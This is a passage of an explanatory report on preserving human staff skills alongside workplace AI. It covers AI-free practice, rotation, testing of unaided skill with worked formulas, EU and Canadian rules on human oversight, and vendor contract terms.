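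A sextant usually fixes a ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within a few yards. The Navy revived the sextant anyway because it still works when GPS fails. For the same reason, the benefits office would keep eight caseworkers who are slower and less accurate than its AI.

The Navy was also lucky that other people had kept the skill. International rules require merchant-ship officers to learn celestial navigation, so textbooks and instructors still existed. A ministry that is the only body assessing grid suppliers has nobody to relearn the skill from. A few hours of lessons introduce an officer to the method but won't keep her in practice.

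### Six ways to keep people in practice

Singh and colleagues list several measures employers can use, citing proposals for medicine by Keren and colleagues (2026). These include AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI, staged access, and having people commit to a judgment before consulting the AI. Employers can also rotate staff through unaided work, rehearse outages, and keep junior posts for training.

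These rules and routines take very different amounts of staff time. Suppose each of the ministry's twelve analysts works 220 days a year, and an assessment takes four days without the AI and one day with it.

| Instrument | What the ministry does | Analyst-days lost per year | Share of the unit's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage drill | Everyone works without AI for one day each quarter | 36 | 1% |
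| Staged access | Two recruits each write 20 assessments with an AI that only finds documents (2.5 days each) | 60 | 2% |
| Unaided work before access | Two recruits each write 20 assessments alone | 120 | 5% |
| AI-free cases | Each analyst writes four assessments a year alone | 144 | 5% |
| Junior posts kept for training | Two recruits work at half the normal output for a year | 220 | 8% |
| Rotation | Two analysts at a time work without AI, all year | 330 | 13% |

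A 2026 article by the consultancy BCG gives examples of **AI-free work**. An Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, where staff discuss case studies, do design exercises and hear briefings. An American telecommunications company is introducing an annual three-day contest in which teams build something without AI. The bank's sessions may be good for staff, but they don't include the work the AI has taken over, and Bainbridge doubted that people retain what they don't practice. It would be better for staff to work on real cases. To protect the public, the AI could check each case after the person has finished but before the decision goes out.

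Ong and colleagues want hospitals to consider quotas of unaided cases, although the FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying. Quotas are riskier for pilots than for offices, because a pilot who is short of hours might fly by hand in bad weather to reach one, whereas an office can choose a case that isn't urgent. Without a quota, busy analysts will probably put off their unaided cases indefinitely. Some cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested requiring clinicians to do a certain amount of work without AI.

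**Unaided work before access** is meant to prevent never-skilling. Ong and colleagues suggest withholding clinical AI from trainees until they have basic competence. Singh and colleagues describe a milder rule at the oil company Shell, where new staff must frame a problem before they use AI. In the stricter version described by their source, BCG, juniors must also test their assumptions and produce a baseline analysis before using AI to refine it. BCG reports better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress toward independent work, but gives no figures and no comparison with juniors who followed the old routine. The experiments on students and programmers suggest that Shell is right to put unaided work first. Employers should still require recruits to pass an unaided test before they get access, because a recruit can write 20 poor assessments and learn little.

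Under **staged access**, a recruit could first get an AI that finds documents, then one that comments on her drafts, and finally one that writes. She would lose less of the AI's help than under a complete ban, and may be less tempted to use a chatbot on her phone. But nobody seems to have tested which kinds of help are harmless at which stage.

**Rotation** has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from a hospital that wasn't trying to preserve skill. The Japanese endoscopists, who moved back and forth between rooms with and without AI, kept their unaided skill. The Polish doctors also alternated, but their unaided detection rate fell. Neither study compared rotating doctors with doctors who always had AI, which is the comparison an employer would need.

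Drills come in two kinds. BCG describes companies that slip invented facts and odd answers into training to see whether staff notice. Ong and colleagues suggest unannounced breaks from AI, which reveal whether people can do the work themselves. An office needs both, because someone who spots a bad draft may be unable to write a good one. Both kinds reveal weaknesses more than they fix them, since four days a year is very little practice. A break from AI also has to cut off the backup AI, or it will only test whether staff can switch to another chatbot.

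**Junior posts** take the longest to produce a benefit. McKinsey, another consultancy, passes on advice to keep hiring early-career staff and accept that they reduce capacity at first. It reports that Bank of America is taking on nearly 4,000 interns and campus recruits in 2026, as many as the year before, while redesigning their roles around AI. The posts still exist, but the hiring figure doesn't measure whether the people in them learn what their predecessors learned. A fair test would follow recruits until they become senior, which no employer has had time to do.

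The ministry could sensibly start with the quarterly drill and four unaided cases per analyst, which together would take about 7% of its time. It could reduce the time spent on unaided cases by exempting analysts whose skills it can do without.

### Making people explain their work

An easier approach is to let people use AI as they like and then check that they understand the result. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 edition. Authors may use AI, but each paper must include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

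The rules are an experiment, and it is too early to judge them. One weakness is that an author could read out an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but live questioning would take far more of the reviewers' time.

The ministry has fewer documents, so the head of the unit could pick one assessment a week and spend ten minutes asking its author why she trusts the supplier's figures and what would change her mind. According to BCG, managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess how well employees challenge AI outputs as well as how well they use them. Both methods give people a reason to read what they sign, but they can't replace tests without AI because they don't show that people could have produced the work themselves.

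### Measuring what people can still do

Very few professions regularly test experienced people. Ong and colleagues mention the British screening program for diabetic eye disease, which routinely measures how accurately its human graders read images. For offices, a 2026 opinion piece in Social Europe proposes a "dependency index," the gap between what staff achieve with and without the AI, and says that almost no institution records it.

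The gap between scores with and without the AI is useful for planning because it shows how much performance would fall in an outage. But it can mislead as a measure of skill. In the ministry's Unit B, 90 of every 100 assessments are acceptable with the AI and 70 without it, a gap of 20. If a better model raises the first figure to 95, the gap grows to 25, although nobody has lost any skill. The institution should therefore report the unaided score and treat a drop in it as the warning.

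It also needs enough cases to tell a drop from bad luck. Let $p_1$ be the share of unaided cases that staff get right in the first round of testing and $p_2$ the share in the second. The number of cases needed in each round is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the expected size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives

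$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290.$$

Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 80 cases per round. Even with 290 cases per round, the office would miss one in five real ten-point falls. It would need somewhat more cases than the formula gives if each person does many of them, because one weak analyst can then pull down the whole result.

The benefits office could manage this. Its eight specialists each decide about five claims a day without AI, so 290 claims would take each specialist about seven days, which they could spread over the year and count as their regular practice. In the ministry, 290 full assessments would take 1,160 analyst-days, or 44% of the unit's year. The unit would have to pool its results with those of similar units or use shorter exercises. If it gave analysts an hour to find what is wrong in an old supplier's accounts, 290 exercises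 would take each analyst about three days. The exercises should include faults that nobody has rehearsed, for the reason the FAA gives.

The time an institution would need to rebuild a skill matters as much as its current level. A unit that could recover in a month can accept a low score, but one that would need two years, as the Finnish accountants did, can't. The only way to find out is to have a few people try. If skill recovers quickly at first and then more slowly, as in Caosun and Aral's model, an early result gives a rough forecast. Let $g_0$ be the distance from full skill at the start, $g_t$ the distance after $t$ months of unaided work, and $g^*$ the distance that the institution can accept. The total time needed is

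$$T = t\,\frac{\ln(g_0/g^*)}{\ln(g_0/g_t)}.$$

Suppose some of Unit C's analysts start at 45, against a full skill of 70, and reach 55 after three months without the AI. Their distance from full skill has shrunk from 25 points to 15. If the ministry would accept 65, a distance of 5, they need about nine and a half months in total. The forecast is crude, because a few people's scores after three months are uncertain, but the ministry could use it to decide whether to plan for weeks or for most of a year.

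### What the law requires

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act bear on competence. Article 4, on AI literacy, as adopted in 2024, requires organizations to take measures so that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, which includes staying alert to automation bias and being able to disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A system that helps decide who gets public benefits would normally count as high-risk, but one that drafts assessments of grid suppliers probably wouldn't.

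In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the high-risk duties, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. They would also replace the literacy duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage organizations to train their staff. An office should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply to it. The proposal contained no test of unaided skill, so it doesn't change whether the Act requires one.

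The EU's AI Act requires AI literacy, but by this it means understanding AI, not the work that the AI does. The Act also requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". A strict regulator could interpret this to include doing the work without AI, but the Act doesn't say so or require proof. The World Economic Forum piece criticizes Articles 4 and 14 of the Act for assuming that people's competence keeps pace with the machine. It makes a similar point about Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machines. Regulators expect the human involved to have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the data, but a person can lose that knowledge after being appointed. The piece recommends that the law require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

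Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closer to requiring a fallback. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, and sorts them into four levels by possible impact. At the upper two levels, a department must have a contingency plan or a backup system in case the automated one is unavailable. At the highest level, staff must take recurring training, and the department must be able to verify that they completed it. But the backup could be another AI, and completing a course doesn't prove that someone can decide a case.

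These rules can also miss the combined effect of many systems. The Social Europe piece points out that the AI Act assesses systems one at a time, while an institution may lose its judgment to dozens of unremarkable systems, none of them risky by itself. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from a research lab at the bank Santander, tries to measure the total. Its method scores each role before it is automated for risks such as hard-to-document knowledge and the lack of a manual fallback. It also triggers a warning when automated steps take up 80% of the time in a whole process.

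The lab's own experts chose the weights and thresholds and applied them only to stylized roles. The warning also has an odd exception. It appears in an example where all five steps of granting a loan are automated, but disappears if regulation requires a human to supervise one step, even though the automated share is still exactly 80%. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues reason that such a process keeps a point from which people can recover, but that is true only if the supervisor can still assess a loan, which nobody has checked.

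The law requires airline pilots to demonstrate manual flying skill, but none of the office rules described here requires staff to demonstrate that they can work without AI. A government could start by requiring only agencies that name human staff as their fallback to test those staff without the AI once a year and publish the results.

### What to put in the contract

The contract an agency signs can also leave it unable to manage without an AI. The Finnish accounting firm recovered partly because its staff could still open the old program and study years of its reports. An agency that rents an online service may lose the records when the contract ends. It should therefore secure its own copy of every piece of advice and its sources, in a format that other software can read. The copy should also show what staff changed and why, since a newcomer would learn little about judgment from finished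 drafts alone.

The same firm didn't know everything its old program did, so it failed to ask for an essential step in the new one. A contract can require the vendor to describe each step the system performs and to announce changes in advance. The agency should own the instructions and checklists that its staff write for the system. It should also keep a private set of past cases with known outcomes for testing any rival system. If the vendor sees those cases, it can tune its product to them, and they lose their value as a test.

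In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves from being stuck with one vendor, through contract terms on transferring knowledge and on moving data and models elsewhere. These terms are more useful if the agency uses them. Once a year, it could run a second supplier's system on its past cases and time the changeover.

No contract can guarantee that the service will continue. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two models in June 2026, a notice period in a customer's contract would have made no difference. An agency with its own records and test cases could have begun moving to another model that day, and staff who had practiced could have handled the urgent cases until the new model was ready.
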